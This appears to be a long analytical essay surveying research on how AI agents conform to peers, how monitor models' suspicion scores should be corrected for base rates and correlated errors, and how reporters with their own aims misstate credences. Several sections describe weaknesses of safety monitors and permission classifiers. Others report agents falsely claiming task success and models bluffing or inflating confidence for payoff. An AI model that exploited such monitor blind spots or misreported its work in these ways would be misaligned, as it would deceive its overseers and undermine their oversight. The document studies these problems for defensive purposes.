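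In the table, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B drifted slightly downwards on myths on average, yet their populations came to believe them. The simulations used a separate fitted rule for each claim, so a model's drift on true claims couldn't affect its beliefs about the Great Wall. Dhayalkar's explanation, that the models' overall upward drift was strong enough to prevail, therefore can't be right as it stands. Perhaps the two simulated myths weren't typical of the 15, or perhaps the drift depends on the agents' current probabilities, and these populations spent most of their time where it was upward. Dhayalkar recommends testing a model's drift on known myths in pairs before putting it in a group, but both of these models would pass if a developer looked only at the average.

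The models also had the unusual task of treating the planted credence as their own and answering with only a number, without reasoning. The simulated populations started at average credences of 30, 50 or 70%, regardless of what the model itself would have said about the claim. Agents that began with their own opinion of the Great Wall myth might have started much lower. No model had more than 9 billion parameters. The results show that groups of small models can become confident of a falsehood without any new evidence, but they don't show how often groups of the strongest current models do.

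### Teams that know who the expert is

In Dhayalkar's experiments, the models had no reason to think that the other participant knew better. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave models a reason to think so in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, which adapted three exercises that psychologists use with human teams. In one, a team has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by usefulness for survival. The score is the total distance between each item's position in the team's ranking and in NASA's, so lower is better. Lost at Sea is a similar exercise about a yacht fire. In the third, a team ranks four candidates for student president.

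Each team had four agents, running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or a mixture of the two. One agent received the expert information. The team discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted. In some runs the researchers told the agents which one was the expert, instructed them to start from the expert's complete ranking, and warned them against compromising.

| Average error | Expert alone | Team that didn't know the expert | Team that knew the expert | Team of four experts |
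|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Identifying the expert made almost no difference on the two survival tasks. Mixing an expert with non-experts hurt performance, and the harm grew as teams went from two agents to eight. Discussion itself didn't cause the harm, because teams in which all four agents had the expert information did about as well as one expert alone.

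Pappu and colleagues used another language model to classify what the agents said. On two of the three tasks, teams did worse when non-experts proposed more compromises and better when non-experts deferred more often. In one conversation, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the team would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in heated spacesuits. A non-expert replied that both sides had valid points and suggested ranking the heater eighth.

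The researchers connect this to the debate over preemption, in which Zagzebski holds that an expert's view should replace one's own reasons. The agents' behaviour is also hard to defend on the total evidence view, which treats the expert's view as evidence to weigh alongside one's own reasons. The non-experts had no special information about the task, and in many teams the expert was a copy of the same model, so its ranking already took into account nearly everything they could have added. Weighing that ranking as evidence should therefore have brought them very close to it.

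Telling agents to copy the expert exactly, an instruction found by an automatic prompt search, reduced the error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, though an expert alone had an error of 13.6 in that test. Compromising also has an advantage. When one agent was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the team, the team's performance barely suffered. An agent that copies whoever the prompt calls an expert would lose this protection if the prompt was wrong about who the expert was.

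The researchers also tested teams of different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They report that teams that didn't know which member was the expert fell 6 to 41% short of their "best member". This term refers to whichever model got each question right, which can change from question to question, so no single model could meet that standard.

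Compared with the best single model, the teams did better than the headline suggests:

| Accuracy | Best single model | Team that didn't know the expert | Team that knew the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% |

Teams that knew which model was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, although with only 100 questions per benchmark, the smaller differences could be chance. A real team wouldn't have this help, because the researchers used the answer key to pick a model that had answered correctly whenever there was one. Still, unlike the ranking tasks, the benchmarks suggest that much of these teams' problem was not knowing whom to follow, since they made reasonable use of that knowledge once they had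 it.

### Role labels and real specialisms

A real team might instead rely on labels such as "clinical physician" or "chemist". In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) tested whether the accuracy of such labels matters. They built networks of 48 agents from a general model and 14 specialised ones. Developers had made the specialised models by further training the general model or its predecessor for fields such as medicine, chemistry and mathematics. The agents discussed statements about which drugs treat which conditions. In each of ten rounds, an agent saw its neighbours' role labels and how many of them agreed, disagreed or were unsure.

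Adding the specialists greatly changed how opinions developed. Agents started further apart than when they all ran on the general model, and over ten rounds the share holding the most common opinion rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. Some agents were consistently more influential than others. But matching the labels to the models' real specialisms had no detectable effect on how much the agents came to agree.

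This is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it might seem. An agent saw the same kind of label whether the researchers had assigned it accurately or at random, and it had no track record to tell the two apart, so it would have had to give the physician the same weight in both cases. Accurate labels could have changed the result only if the medical models' opinions differed noticeably from the other agents', and only three of the 48 agents carried the physician label. Savcisens and colleagues also focused on agreement rather than accuracy, so their main results don't show whether the influential agents deserved their influence.

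### Second thoughts and peer pressure

When an agent changes its answer after reading its peers' answers, it is natural to conclude that the peers changed its mind. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, checked what the agent would have done without them. Five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, the researchers ran each agent's second attempt in three separate versions:

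| What the agent saw before answering again | Answers that changed | Accuracy on these questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own first answer | 37% | 42.2% |
| Its peers' answers | 47% | 44.5% |
| Its peers' answers and reasoning | 51% | 45.9% |

The agents' first answers were right 36.9% of the time, so more than half of the eventual improvement came from the agents reconsidering on their own. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents reconsidered on their own or read each other's reasoning, but reading each other's reasoning took 57% more tokens.

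To isolate the effect of peers, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 cases in which an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of these (29%), the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing its peers' choices. The switches included 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 changes from one wrong answer to another. The 29% probably overstates the peers' influence, because an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on a second try. On another benchmark, GPT-4o's first answers differed between two identical runs 22% of the time. The 10-point difference between the first two rows of the table is a more cautious measure.

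About half of the agents that were wrong, and stayed wrong when they reconsidered alone, had no peer whose right answer they could adopt. When at least one peer was right, a wrong agent adopted the right answer 33% of the time, while an agent that was already right switched to a peer's wrong answer 24% of the time, after an adjustment for how many peers supported the agent's original choice. The agents therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but only slightly.

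The agents responded much more strongly to the number of peers who gave an answer. When the researchers constructed the peers' answers, the agents were right 6% of the time if none of four peers was right, 14% if one was, 61% if two were and 89% if three were. Relying on the number of peers who agree is risky here, because these peers represented copies of one model, whose errors tend to coincide.

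The form of a peer's message mattered too. In another test, a single peer gave a wrong answer with different kinds of support:

| Support for the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it | Qwen3-Plus adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| A bare claim that it was correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| Generic text that didn't solve the problem | 78% | 12% | 36% |
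| A plausible but wrong argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

Adding irrelevant text to a peer's claim raised GPT-4o's rate of adopting it by 13 points compared with the bare claim and lowered DeepSeek's by 12. DeepSeek's reaction is more sensible, since irrelevant text shouldn't make an answer more credible, and a peer that can't explain its answer may be guessing. But a plausible argument persuaded all three models more often than irrelevant text did. The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed especially easy to mislead, so the table exaggerates how often GPT-4o would give in on ordinary questions and isn't a fair basis for ranking the three models.

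Telling agents to resist their peers doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Hao and colleagues could predict fairly well which agents would adopt a peer's answer, but they were much worse at predicting which adoptions would be harmful. When they told the 20% of agents most likely to switch to be more independent, those agents made fewer new errors but also fewer corrections, and accuracy didn't detectably improve.

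Debate can make groups of weaker models less accurate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B agents into groups of three and compared a vote after two rounds of debate with a vote on the first answers. Accuracy fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU for a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, but rose from 88% to 93% on school mathematics for a group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama agents. Overall, agents abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

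Starting accuracy could explain part of this. Suppose an agent answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. If it then abandons 10% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, it loses eight right answers and gains only six. Hao and colleagues studied questions on which most first answers were wrong, so there were more errors to correct. Starting accuracy can't explain everything, however, because three Mistral agents started at only 34% on MMLU and still fell to 24%.

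Agents in Wynn and colleagues' groups were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else agreed with it. Social pressure could explain this, but so could reasonable doubt, since two peers who agree with each other are a good reason to reconsider. A prompt that offered the agents a payoff for every right answer and told them to maximize it did not significantly reduce harmful changes, and in many cases increased them. The agents may therefore have switched because they couldn't tell which answer was right, rather than because they put agreement ahead of accuracy.

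### When stated agreement hides something

An agent that switches to the majority's answer may still have information against that answer. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for such information inside four open-weight models. They used statements that take two steps to complete, such as one that requires identifying the country where the Sagrada Familia is and then naming its capital. The answer is Madrid, and the intermediate step, Spain, never appears in the conversation. After the agent had answered correctly by itself, three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent had to answer again.

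At the moment the agent began its second answer, the researchers checked whether its internal activity still represented Spain. They used a method called the Jacobian lens, which translates the activity in a model's intermediate layers into the words it is disposed to produce later. They counted how often the link was among the top 100 words, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated link that had nothing to do with the conversation. The table gives this difference, in percentage points, for agents that had switched to the peers' answer:

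| Model | Agents that gave in | Original link, with the first answer visible | Original link, with the first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 | 43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 | 29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 3 | 25 |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the agent's first answer with a note that it had submitted one. The link was still detectable in all four models, so the agents could work out Spain from the question while answering "Rome", and weren't just inferring it from the word "Madrid" in the transcript.

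These results don't show that the agents secretly believed the answer was Madrid. Any model that understands a question about the Sagrada Familia might represent Spain, whatever answer it reaches. The agents also represented the link behind the peers' answer. Ni and Zou make the same reservation, and use "dissent" to mean a represented premise, not a belief. They first tried to read the agent's preferred answer directly. In a basic test where a coordinator told the agent which multiple-choice letter to report, that method didn't rank the agent's own letter first in any of 1,000 cases.

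In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening the representation of the link brought some agents back to their original answer. This suggests the information could still affect those models' answers. The same intervention didn't work in Gemma, even though the link was about as easy to detect there.

How often agents gave in to wrong peers is the more practical finding for anyone who reads the agent's report next. Suppose a reader thinks the three peers are as likely to be right as wrong, and then sees a fourth agent agree with them. Suppose also that the fourth agent knew the answer before the conversation, as in this experiment, and always agrees with peers who are right. Llama agreed with wrong peers 90% of the time, so its agreement is only 1.1 times as likely if the peers are right as if they are wrong. It should raise the reader's probability that the peers are right from 50% to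 about 53%. Qwen3.5-4B agreed with wrong peers only 8% of the time, so its agreement should raise that probability from 50% to about 93%.

That 8% depended on the agent being able to see its own first answer. When that answer was hidden, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89% of the time, which makes its agreement almost as uninformative as Llama's. Something similar could happen in a coding pipeline that shortens an agent's history to save space and deletes its first judgement. The developer can guard against this by recording each agent's credence before it reads anyone else's, keeping that number in its history, and passing it on with the revised one.

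## When to accept a monitor model's suspicion score

A reported probability may be wrong for the cases at hand even if no other agent has influenced it. Suppose a monitor reads a patch and reports a 90% probability that it is bad. The monitor was well calibrated in testing, where 10% of the patches were bad, but in everyday use only one patch in 1,000 is bad.

A receiver that adopts the monitor's 90% assumes that 90% of patches with this score are bad in everyday use, as they were in testing. A receiver that weighs the score as evidence assumes that the monitor gives this score to the same share of good patches and the same share of bad patches as it did in testing. If bad patches are rarer in everyday use than in testing, these assumptions can't both be true, because either the likelihood ratio or the final odds must have changed.

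### Correcting for the base rate

The base rate is the share of cases that are bad. In testing, the odds on a patch being bad were 1 to 9 before the monitor reported and 9 to 1 afterwards, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 81. In everyday use the odds start at 1 to 999. Multiplying by 81 gives 81 to 999, or about 7.5%. In general,

corrected odds = reported odds × (odds of a bad case in use / odds of a bad case in testing).

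Counting patches gives the same answer. Suppose that among 1,000 test patches, the monitor gave this score to 45 of the 100 bad ones and 5 of the 900 good ones. Among 100,000 patches in everyday use, 100 are bad. At the same rates, the monitor would give this score to 45 of them and to 555 of the 99,900 good ones, so only 45 of the 600 patches with this score would be bad.

*StepShield* (2026) tested a language-model monitor that caught 95.4% of rogue agent runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Since 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, 60% of its alerts were right. If one run in 1,000 were rogue, the same rates would make fewer than 2% of its alerts right. *HALLMARK* (2026) makes a similar calculation for models that look for invented citations. If 2% of citations are invented, only 4.0% of the citations GPT-5.1 flags are invented, compared with 9.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which catches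 fewer but raises far fewer false alarms. Gemini's alerts would be more reliable than GPT-5.1's at any base rate, because the ranking depends only on the ratio of each model's hit rate to its false-alarm rate. Test results can therefore show which monitor's alerts are more likely to be right even when the base rate is too uncertain to estimate how likely.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested what happens when only the base rate changes. The researchers used a model to estimate the share of good answers, which was actually about 51%. Calibrating the model's scores on a sample with 30% good answers made the estimate 14 percentage points too low, and calibrating on a sample with 70% made it 14 points too high. A correction based on the model's hit and false-alarm rates kept the estimate within 0.7 points of the true figure on average.

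### When the correction fails

The correction is valid if the monitor's scores have the same distribution in use as in testing, both within good cases and within bad cases. Statisticians call a change in only the proportion of good and bad cases prior probability shift, or label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that under this kind of shift, hit and false-alarm rates measured on one set of cases also apply to another.

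A different kind of change leaves the reported number correct. Suppose 90% of patches with a certain risky pattern are bad wherever they appear, and everyday work has fewer bad patches only because fewer patches have the pattern. A patch with the pattern is still 90% likely to be bad, and lowering the estimate to 7.5% would be a serious mistake. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this covariate shift, and notes that other changes alter both how the scores behave and the probabilities they support.

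The receiver can sometimes tell these cases apart without learning which patches were bad, by counting how often the monitor gives a score of 90%. If the 7.5% is right, about 6 patches in every 1,000 should get that score, but if the 90% is right, at most 1.1 can, since otherwise more than one patch in 1,000 would be bad.

The bad patches used in testing may also differ from real ones. If a tester planted obvious faults and real faults get the 90% score only a tenth as often, the likelihood ratio falls from 81 to about 8 and the corrected probability falls from 7.5% to 0.8%. Low scores are less reassuring too, because more real bad patches get them than testing suggested.

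Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a classifier that decides whether the agent may carry out certain actions without asking the user. According to gu-log (2026), Anthropic found that the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so the gap doesn't show how much using synthetic cases affects the miss rate. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found a much higher miss rate on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear.

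The correction also requires calibrated scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating before anyone adjusts them for a new base rate. If only 60% of the test patches with a 90% score had been bad, the likelihood ratio would be 13.5, and the corrected probability would be 1.3%.

A monitor can also lose its calibration when it starts watching a different agent. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined a program that predicts from an agent's early steps whether the agent will succeed. Even within one benchmark, the program stayed better calibrated on some new agent systems than on others.

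A developer may also update the monitor. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that how harshly models graded essays changed between versions. Having the old and new versions grade the same 20 essays would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest change would take about 100 essays. This check takes little effort, but it can't detect a change in the cases themselves.

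### Estimating how common bad cases are

The receiver rarely knows the base rate in everyday use. One way to estimate it is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose the *StepShield* monitor flags 6.0% of an agent's runs. Using the rates measured in testing, the estimated base rate of bad runs is (6.0 − 5.6) / 89.8, or about 0.45%. But if the false-alarm rate is really 5.9% rather than 5.6%, the base rate is only 0.11%. When bad runs are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can cause a proportionally large error in the estimated base rate.

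The formula is also unstable if the monitor is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). It is useless if the monitor flags nothing, as in a batch of conversations described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where a judge found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. Collecting more labelled cases doesn't fully solve these problems. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that a larger sample would narrow the range of error in its own audit, but someone would still have to assume that the labelled cases resemble the new ones.

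Real base rates may be very low. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is less than one moderate alert per 10,000 runs. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the 90% score in the patch example would support a probability of only 0.8%. But the alerts don't include cases the monitor missed, so they can't establish the base rate alone.

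Researchers sometimes have to use a related figure as the base rate of misbehavior. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict that an agent is about to act unethically, assumes a base rate of 8%, the estimated share of user requests that are malicious. The paper acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often models misbehave.

### Acting on a score without believing it

A receiver can reject the 90% and still stop the patch. Suppose letting a bad patch through does 50 times as much harm as stopping a good one. If the patch is bad with probability p, the expected harm is 1 − p from stopping it and 50p from letting it through. Stopping it is better when p is above 1/51, or about 2%, so at 7.5% the receiver should stop the patch even though it is probably fine.

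The receiver still has to correct the score before comparing it with the threshold. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a corrected probability of 2% corresponds to a reported score of about 69%. A receiver that used the raw scores would stop every patch scored above 2%, including many with only about a 1 in 5,400 chance of being bad.

The receiver therefore lacks total trust in the monitor. Total trust would require the receiver to be at least 90% confident on learning that the monitor is at least 90% confident. The receiver also should not let the monitor decide which patches to stop based on the monitor's own probabilities. But it can set an automatic gate at 69% and let the monitor's scores control it. The receiver then relies on the monitor to rank patches, but uses its own estimate of the base rate and its own judgment of how bad each kind of error would be.

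Stopping every run that a monitor flags can do more harm than ignoring the monitor. For the *StepShield* monitor, suppose a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed rogue run as 50. If one run in 1,000 is rogue, stopping every flagged run does about 58 units of harm per 1,000 runs, nearly all of it from false alarms, while ignoring the monitor does 50. If two runs in 1,000 are rogue, the totals are about 60 and 100. So whether the receiver should let this monitor decide depends on a difference in base rates that it might struggle to measure. If stopping a run just means asking a person to look at it, a false alarm does less harm and the case for following the monitor is stronger.

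Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* compares the company's classifier with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one of the permission requests each saw with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users.

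To justify letting the classifier decide, it must raise few false alarms as well as catch more dangerous commands, because a gate that blocked everything would catch them all. According to gu-log, the classifier's false-alarm rate on 10,000 real actions was 0.4%. With that rate and a miss rate of 17%, stopping flagged actions would be worthwhile if more than about one action in 10,000 were harmful, assuming that letting a harmful action through is 50 times as bad as stopping a harmless one.

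Anthropic also says that actions such as reading files and searching text skip the classifier. This raises the base rate of harmful actions among those that remain, but it makes an alert more believable only if the classifier would have flagged some of the skipped actions by mistake.

### Monitors that resemble the agent they check

A monitor may be less likely to notice a mistake it would have made itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give higher marks to models that resemble them. Nine judge models marked the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, using their own knowledge instead of an answer key.

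The researchers measured similarity from the models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the average probability that two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracy would reach if their errors were independent. For example, two models that are each right 70% of the time on questions with four options would agree 52% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 64% of the time, κ is 0.12 / 0.48, or 0.25.

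The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy could explain much of this, because accurate models both resemble strong judges and deserve high marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had been right more often on the multiple-choice questions (51% versus 41%).

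The link between similarity and higher marks is a correlation. Goel and colleagues caution that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. Shared errors are still a plausible explanation, as they were for the judges that Kim and colleagues tested. Both studies also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Sharing blind spots with the coding agent makes a monitor less reliable, especially when it clears a patch. Suppose 10% of patches are bad, and two monitors each flag 5% of good patches. The first misses 20% of bad patches, while the second resembles the coding agent and misses 50%. A patch flagged by the first monitor has a 64% chance of being bad, compared with 53% for one flagged by the second. But a patch cleared by the second monitor is more than twice as likely to be bad as one cleared by the first (5.5% versus 2.3%).

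### Models that rate their own work leniently

A model that checks its own work has a further problem. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested ten models and varied only how the work appeared in the conversation. In some conditions, a model rated a patch in a fresh conversation, where it was presented as a user's submission. In others, the model rated the patch in the same response where it wrote the patch, or in its next turn.

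When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, in 99% of comparisons it rated a patch that passed the tests above one that failed. The figure fell to 92% when it rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same response. The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by subtracting a constant.

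In another setting, misleading comments in a repository had led models to write insecure code. A model was up to five times as likely to approve the patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. Just telling a model who had written the patch usually changed its rating by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Giving one of the models more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

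This leniency shows that a monitor's reliability on others' work may not carry over to its own. Developers often test monitors on fixed examples that other models or people have written. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, it scored 99% even in the conversation formats that made GPT-5 lenient towards itself. A developer who relied on that kind of test would expect the monitor to judge its own patches much better than it does, and might set the wrong threshold. Moving the work into a fresh conversation avoids most of the problem. Khullar and colleagues used fairly simple tasks, so the effect in long agent runs could be larger or smaller.

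### Why the agent's own account is not a second witness

A separate monitor can still depend on what the agent tells it. Suppose a coding agent writes that all the tests passed, and a monitor that reads only this summary reports a 5% probability of a fault. The score gives no new evidence to a receiver that has already read the summary, so it could help only if the monitor interprets the summary better than the receiver does.

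The summary itself may be weak evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with what had happened. In some groups of customer-service tasks, agents claimed success in 45 to 48% of the cases in which they had failed, compared with 3% in telecom tasks. Suppose an agent always claims success when it succeeds, and the receiver initially assigns a 50% probability to success. A claim of success should raise that probability to only 69% if the agent also claims success in 45% of its failures, but to 97% if it does so in 3% of them.

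Language models were poor at spotting these false claims. Simple word-frequency classifiers found four to eight times as many as the best language-model judge for the same number of human reviews. An agent's words may therefore be useful evidence even when a monitor shouldn't believe them.

Claude Code's designers avoid the problem by giving the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but none of the agent's commentary (*Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*). This makes the classifier's judgement more independent, but it may remove an honest explanation of an action that looks suspicious.

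### Combining several monitors

If one monitor's alert is hard to believe, a developer might add more monitors. Suppose one run in 1,000 is rogue, and three monitors flag the same run, each with the *StepShield* monitor's likelihood ratio of about 17. If their errors were independent, the receiver could multiply the three ratios and reach an 83% probability that the run is rogue.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real panels fall short of this. The measure is

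effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

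In Kohli's main task, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the nine judges were also worth only about two independent votes on RewardBench, where they picked the better of two responses and the right answers were more definite.

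Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, included much newer models. These are their results on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench:

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
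| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three models from one family, or three leading models from different companies, are thus worth far fewer than three independent votes. Mistakes in the answer key may again account for some of the correlation, especially in the strongest panel. Hossain and colleagues found that adding errors to the key barely changed the result for their open-weight judges, but those judges made many more mistakes of their own, so the finding may not hold for the strongest models.

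The number of effective votes also doesn't determine accuracy, since the strongest panel had the fewest effective votes and the most accurate majority. As a rough adjustment, the receiver could raise a single monitor's likelihood ratio to the power of the number of effective votes. For three monitors as closely correlated as the Gemini judges, this reduces the 83% to about 9%.

Using different models sometimes helps. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) checked product descriptions with seven models and three prompts for each. Three different models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. They estimated that all 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

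*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that adding a monitor from a different model family was no better than adding an equally skilled one from the same family. In the study, 24 open-weight models from nine families looked for deliberate faults hidden in short programs. A monitor's score was its average detection rate across thresholds that flagged at most 10% of good programs. The best single monitor, chosen on separate data, scored 0.733 on new cases, and the best three-monitor panel chosen in advance scored 0.723.

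Skilled monitors also agreed with each other more, partly because they found the same real faults. A developer who looks for monitors that disagree may therefore end up with bad ones. Koran and colleagues had earlier found that varied panels usually beat a single stronger model. Jha also found that a panel beat an ordinary monitor, but it did not beat its own best member. All of Jha's monitors had at most 32 billion parameters, and the panels averaged their scores, so stronger models or a better way of combining scores might improve on these results.

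With enough labelled cases, the receiver doesn't have to assume anything about independence. Three monitors that each flag or clear a patch can produce only eight combinations. A developer can count how often each combination occurs among good patches and among bad ones, and use the ratio directly. It is difficult to find enough bad patches, particularly ones that most of the monitors cleared.

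## Reporters with their own aims, and forecasts that change the outcome

Counts like these help only while the monitors keep reporting the same way. A reporter that gains from a particular decision has a reason to change its reports once it knows how the receiver uses them. Even a reporter with no stake in the decision can mislead if its forecast affects the event it predicts.

### When the reporter gains from a higher number

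Suppose training rewarded the second model for every patch that got merged, so it does best when the coding agent is slightly too confident. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a reporter can communicate. Economists call such reports cheap talk, because the sender loses nothing by sending a message and the receiver can't check it.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of the model. The reporter knows a number ω, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Here ω can be the second model's credence that the patch is safe. The receiver chooses a number a and loses (a − ω)². The reporter loses (a − ω − b)², so it does best when a exceeds ω by b, the reporter's bias. Both know the bias, which is 0.1 in this example.

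The second model would not keep reporting its exact credence. If the coding agent believed every number, the second model would add 0.1 to its credence, and if the coding agent learned to subtract 0.1, the second model would add 0.2. But the coding agent can believe a coarser message that gives only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". On hearing "below 0.3" it should move to 0.15, the middle of that range, and on hearing "above 0.3" it should move to 0.65. If the second model's credence is exactly 0.3, it wants the coding agent at 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. At lower credences it prefers 0.15 and at higher ones it prefers 0.65, so it has no reason to lie about which side of 0.3 its credence is on. If it reports "0.42", the coding agent should take this to mean only "above 0.3" and move to 0.65.

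Finer messages fail because each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4. Three ranges would take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which is more than the whole scale. A bias of 0.01 allows seven ranges, but with a bias of 0.25 or more, the reporter can't convey anything.

Both agents do worse this way than they would if the second model reported honestly. The coding agent's expected loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it hears nothing and zero if it hears the truth. The second model's expected loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if that model could commit to honesty.

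### What language models do when exaggeration pays

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the true number, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked each for a message. The main results exclude one model that gave too many unusable answers. The others mostly stated the true number plus their bias rather than a coarse range, so with a bias of 0.08, a model that saw 0.50 would say 0.58. Telling them to maximize their payoff rather than be honest made almost no difference.

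A receiver that knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, so these models revealed far more than the theory predicts. But the coding agent usually won't know what the second model's training rewarded. The pattern also may not last, because the reasoning models were able to coarsen their reports, at least with a hint. When told how many ranges the theory allowed, they stated a correct range in 20 to 99% of their messages.

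Models can also destroy information that no receiver can recover. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a user who either pays an agent to do a task or does it herself with more effort. The agent privately learns whether it will probably succeed, then reports high or low confidence. It receives its fee even if it fails, so failure can hurt only its reputation. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round game. If the user expected honesty, she would attribute every failure to bad luck, so the agent could bluff without hurting its reputation.

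A language model then played the agent and was told its true probability of success. It claimed high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. A claim of high confidence was therefore only about 1.8 times as likely on a task it would probably complete as on one it would probably fail. Such a claim should raise a user's probability that the agent would probably complete the task from 50% to 64%, whereas an honest agent's claim would raise it to 100%.

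The researchers also gave the model real mathematics questions and let it judge its own chances. Outside the game, its average confidence was 10 percentage points higher than its accuracy. Inside the game, the gap was 19 points. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right:

| | Outside the game | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in right answers minus wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
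| Accuracy when it reported at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Arghal and colleagues estimate that, with the bluffing they measured in the first experiment, a trusting user would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed would still lose about 48%, because she couldn't tell which reports were bluffs. These figures come from one model and a simulated user in an explicit game, so they don't show how often models bluff in ordinary work.

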